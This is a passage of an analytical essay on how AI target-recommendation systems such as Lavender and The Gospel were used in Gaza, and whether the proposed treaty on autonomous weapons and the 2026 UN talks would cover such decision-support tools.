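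Targeting tools and the rules for strikes can both contribute to civilian deaths. The death toll depends on the number of strikes and how many civilians each one kills. Faster target production can raise the number of strikes, while commanders' rules on homes, weapons and acceptable deaths largely determine how many people die in each. A permissive rule for strikes on junior militants does much more harm when software supplies thousands of names than when analysts can find only a few.

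But commanders also decided to pursue junior militants, set the score threshold and determined how much checking to require. They could have used the same software to produce a shorter list and checked it more carefully. On the reported facts, the tools made it easier to apply a permissive policy on a large scale, but people chose that policy. How much difference the tools made is unknown, since a military can also destroy a city without machine learning.

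The military probably holds records that investigators could use to answer much of this. Software logs could show when an analyst opened each recommendation, which other sources they consulted and when they approved it. Rejection rates would show whether the review ever changed the outcome. Strike files should contain the expected number of civilian deaths, the limit on such deaths at the time and the reasons for attacking a home. Investigators could then use independent evidence of who died to compare strikes that began with an AI recommendation and similar strikes that did not. They would also need the dated orders that changed the rules, to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the new rules.

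In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined the campaign in calling for immediate transparency about how militaries use AI. To assess the dispute over Gaza, outsiders would need the approval logs and strike files from October and November 2023, when the reported reviews were shortest, as well as a description of the software.

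## What the Gaza case does for the treaty argument

The Stop Killer Robots campaign accepts that Lavender and The Gospel are not autonomous weapons, but it has used them to argue for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It ended its statement on The Gospel by calling for "clear prohibitions and regulations on autonomy in weapons systems". In *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Connolly similarly follows her mention of Israel's target recommendation systems with a paragraph on how urgently states need to negotiate new rules. This connection needs an argument, because rules for weapons that strike without approval would not govern software whose recommendations an officer approves.

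### From the tools to the treaty

Neither text sets the argument out in full, but together they supply these steps:

1. The tools weaken human control, because an officer may approve a recommendation without understanding it.
2. They reduce people to data, as autonomous weapons do.
3. They are part of a trend towards weapons that need no approval.
4. States should therefore agree binding limits on autonomous weapons soon.

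The claim about control depends on the intelligence officers' accounts of hurried reviews, which the military's published rules contradict. If the officers are right, the claim holds, and a treaty clause that only required a person to approve each attack would have changed nothing in Gaza.

The claim about data applies better to Lavender, which scores people, than to The Gospel, which lists buildings. The campaign nevertheless called the use of such systems to produce targets quickly "a grave example of digital dehumanisation" and worried about characteristics such as weight and gait. A weapon's sensors might detect those characteristics, but they are of little use for listing buildings.

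The trend is the hardest part to establish. Connolly writes of "precursor systems", but Lavender is an odd precursor to an autonomous weapon because it reportedly draws on phone and messaging records, which a drone's camera cannot capture. To turn its scores into autonomous strikes, engineers would have to give a weapon a way to recognise each person, such as by face or phone signal, and commanders would have to stop requiring human approval. Connolly's other example, loitering munitions with image recognition in Ukraine, is much closer to an autonomous weapon because those munitions already carry both the sensor and the warhead. Israel's Harpy, which Human Rights Watch lists among autonomous weapons, dates from the 1990s, homes in on radar signals, and did not develop from software that recommends targets.

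The tools could still lead armies to drop human approval of targets, since an army used to giving it in seconds may see little reason to keep it. That is plausible, but neither Connolly nor the campaign points to a military that has dropped it.

The urgency of a treaty doesn't depend on Gaza, because states can see autonomous weapons coming without the example of Lavender. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* called these weapons "already a reality". An Associated Press report carried by PBS, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, was more cautious, noting in August 2026 that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use on the battlefield.

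Gaza is more useful as evidence about human oversight. If analysts working through a list in an office did not check the names properly, someone supervising a weapon already in flight is unlikely to do better. An opponent of the treaty could reply that a human in the loop is evidently a weak safeguard, so there is little reason to insist on one. But Connolly's proposed rules would also limit the weapon's use and require its user to understand it.

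### Would the treaty cover Lavender or The Gospel?

Connolly's article sets out the campaign's proposal for a two-tier treaty. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, and any designed or used to target people, even if someone could control them. Other autonomous weapons, which could include systems designed to destroy incoming missiles, would remain legal but subject to rules.

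All of this applies only to autonomous weapons, so what the treaty covers depends on how it defines them. Connolly uses the Red Cross definition, in which a match between sensor data and a target profile triggers the strike. The definition in the 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons does not mention sensors. It describes a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The table applies both definitions to the tools as reported and to two invented systems.

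| System | Red Cross definition | US definition | Result under the two-tier proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender or The Gospel, with an officer approving each target | Not covered | Not covered | No rule applies |
| A drone that finds and strikes anyone with a high Lavender score, with nobody vetting the names | Covered | Covered | Prohibited, because it targets people |
| A launcher that fires at every building The Gospel lists, with no approval | Unclear, since the data come from earlier surveillance | Probably covered | Prohibited if people cannot meaningfully control it |

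The US wording may therefore be slightly broader in the last case, but both definitions give the same result for the tools as Israel reportedly used them. Even if Lavender "selects" people, both also require the system to attack them.

Both definitions depend only on whether a person intervenes, so even a 20-second approval counts as intervention. Meaningful human control is a stricter test, but the proposal applies it only to systems that already count as autonomous weapons. The US directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", leaves even more room to argue about what is enough.

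Negotiators could write a broader definition. Stop Killer Robots acknowledged in its report on 2025 that states had still not agreed on one. Negotiators could also add a rule on how militaries choose targets before they launch any weapon. Such a rule would cover Lavender, but also a great deal of ordinary intelligence work. States willing to restrict a future weapon may be less willing to open their current targeting process to outside rules.

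### What states have said about human control

Connolly, citing her team's State Positions Monitor, says that most states in the Geneva process want binding rules and that a small group of "highly militarised states" blocks them.

She draws on regional declarations about human control. A conference of Latin American and Caribbean states in 2023 called it "paramount" to keep meaningful human control. Later that year, the Caribbean Community described such control as indispensable, and West African states raised similar concerns in Freetown in April 2024. Switzerland told the 2023 talks that the discussion was moving from terminology towards practical measures at different stages of a weapon's life.

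This is good evidence that the principle has support well beyond the campaign. But the declarations concern autonomous weapons, and a government can want control over those without taking a position on how long an analyst should spend on a name that software recommends. The Swiss emphasis on different stages comes closest to addressing this, since decisions about targets begin long before a launch, though Switzerland was also discussing weapons.

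The campaign has linked Gaza to the treaty more directly than Connolly has. The Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* quotes the campaign as saying that Israel's reported practices had shown the harm of trying to increase "the speed of violence through AI and automation". The article introduces that remark by referring to Israel's reported use of "autonomous weapons systems" as well as AI tools, although the campaign's research team had found no verified report of such weapons in Gaza.

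Other treaty supporters also blur the distinction between AI targeting systems and autonomous weapons. In *Killer robots* (CIVICUS Lens), the civil society alliance CIVICUS moves straight from algorithmic kill lists in Gaza to the statement that autonomous weapons are "part of today's reality". This makes the treaty sound more relevant to Gaza than it is. It also gives the Israeli military the easy and truthful reply that a person approves every target.

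### Did the campaign choose the wrong focus?

Brianna Rosen, an Oxford researcher who worked at the US National Security Council under President Obama, thinks the emphasis on killer robots was a mistake. She told Responsible Statecraft, in *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, that the debate on military AI had long "focused on the wrong question". While diplomats discussed a ban on fully autonomous weapons, militaries built AI into ordinary operations and promised to keep humans in the loop. In her view, Gaza shows that civilians can suffer great harm even when militaries keep that promise, because the human reviews are "essentially perfunctory".

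Rosen's evidence is partly about scale. She said that Israel attacked roughly 25,000 targets in the first two months, more than four times as many as in previous wars in Gaza, and that it could now pursue junior operatives it would once have ignored. World Politics Review's *The Real ‘Killer Robots’ Are Already Here—and They’re Us* contrasts the campaign's long effort to ban delegating lethal decisions to machines with the soldiers who reportedly rubber-stamped Lavender's lists.

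The objection is right about the treaty's scope. The campaign noticed the danger of over-reliance in its first statement on The Gospel, but the remedy it asked for would not have applied to The Gospel. Rosen is less persuasive if she means the work on autonomous weapons was wasted. That work produced the standard of meaningful human control, which describes what was reportedly missing in Gaza better than "human in the loop" does.

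Her own remedy was that the United States should put its broad principles on responsible military AI into practice and persuade other states to do the same. Human Rights Watch has since criticised international declarations of this kind for their abstract language of "responsibility", which it says may obscure states' existing duties. A principle such as "responsible use" would not settle whether 20 seconds is enough time to review a target.

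### Iran and the call for a moratorium

The US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, made the gap harder to ignore. US forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, a data platform from Palantir, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Human Rights Watch writes that senior officials attributed much of the campaign's speed and scale to AI-enabled targeting. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), however, says Maven's exact role was unclear.

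Peter Asaro, the campaign's vice chair, told AFP that both countries had probably used AI to find targets (Malay Mail, 2026). He inferred this from the short planning phase and the large number of targets. For him the question was how far people were actually reviewing the lists, which is also the question about Lavender.

In the first 48 hours in Iran, the two countries reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets, or about 42 an hour. Israel's air force had announced 36 an hour for the first 100 hours in Gaza. The pace is similar, but this is weak evidence of how targets were reviewed, since two air forces shared the work in Iran and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before.

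By June 2026 the campaign and Human Rights Watch were calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would cover these tools and last until states had put safeguards in place, including meaningful human control over speed and scale, deliberate decisions about life and death, and systems whose results people can explain and trace.

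The moratorium answers much of Rosen's objection because it applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous. But the word "basis" leaves a gap. The IDF says its analysts consult other sources and may not rely solely on Lavender's database, so it could claim that Lavender is not the basis of any decision. To close that gap, the moratorium would have to specify whether it also forbids using AI to choose which people an analyst investigates.

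That month, the campaign also signed a broader civil society statement, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which cited both Gaza and Iran. The signatories called on states to halt the use of AI in military targeting and to stop exporting decision support systems for it. They also asked technology companies not to take contracts with militaries that may be violating international law.

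The two appeals are not fully consistent. Human Rights Watch and the campaign listed safeguards that would allow the moratorium to end. The signatories of the joint statement said that technical or procedural fixes could not "at present" prevent the harm, and that meaningful human control of these technologies was not currently possible. The two views are compatible if the safeguards are treated as a distant goal, but a government that wanted to comply would need to know whether better review procedures could ever be enough.

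### The votes and the talks in Geneva

On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted its fourth yearly resolution on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In the committee's first such vote, on 1 November 2023, 164 states were in favour. In 2024, 161 voted in favour and 3 against, with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*).

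The 2023 vote took place before *+972* published its reports on The Gospel and Lavender, so the reports had no visible effect on the number of supporters, though so many states were already in favour that the number could not have grown much. The reports may have made some governments more determined, which a vote count does not measure.

A vote for these resolutions does not commit a state to a treaty. Fewer states support binding rules than voted for the resolutions, and even fewer had said they were ready to negotiate on the text that a group of government experts had been developing in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 such states in August, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported 76 by early September.

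The experts worked under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus. Its 128 member states met for a review conference from 16 to 21 November. Midway through, the Stop Killer Robots campaign announced its count of supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That majority was not enough for a decision, because any member can block one.

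*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the word "protocol", and at about two in the morning on Saturday the draft included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft contained neither.

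States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, leaving open whether it will be legally binding. This is a little stronger than the experts' previous mandate, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", because states have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. But because they must act by consensus, any state can still block its adoption.

### Why Russia, the United States and Israel object

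Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. That explains the vote but not the policy behind it. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, lists the United States and Israel alongside Russia as opponents of binding rules. Fortune (2021) reported that all three had also opposed them in 2021, along with Britain and India.

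Russia, the United States and Israel gave fuller reasons in earlier rounds of the talks. Russia has argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons and needs no adapting. In a 2018 working paper, the United States argued that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties, partly by making commanders more aware of where civilians are. In 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct. Israel has also considered existing law adequate and has said such weapons could have humanitarian as well as military advantages. The American statements predate the current administration, which may have other reasons.

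These governments can draw part of an answer from Gaza. The campaign's legal criticisms of Lavender rest on existing rules, such as the duty to verify targets and the presumption that a person is a civilian. If officers ignored both those rules and the military's own procedures, another treaty might not have stopped them.

Existing law does not specify how much checking is enough. Human Rights Watch argues that a military cannot use AI to create time pressure and then cite that pressure as an excuse. States could make this an explicit treaty rule. That would give investigators a clearer standard, though they would still need access to the military's records to apply it.

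### Whether the new mandate reaches decision support

The mandate probably does not cover the Gaza tools. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, described its subject as "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and said that the process should clarify which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which states can regulate. Nothing in that description covers Lavender. The article also quotes the campaign's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, whose phrase does cover it: "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle".

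States discuss decision support in a separate UN process on AI in the military domain. They held three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where the Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026) linked AI decision support to mass civilian casualties in Gaza. The United States did not attend, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Participants were to consider what the General Assembly might do next but had no mandate to negotiate rules.

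Some treaty supporters want to leave the CCW. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who expects the states most committed to binding rules to consider a separate process if the next two years produce little. The model is the Oslo Process, in which governments negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions without needing everyone's consent. In a similar process, willing states could include decision support in the treaty, but it would bind Israel only if Israel chose to join.
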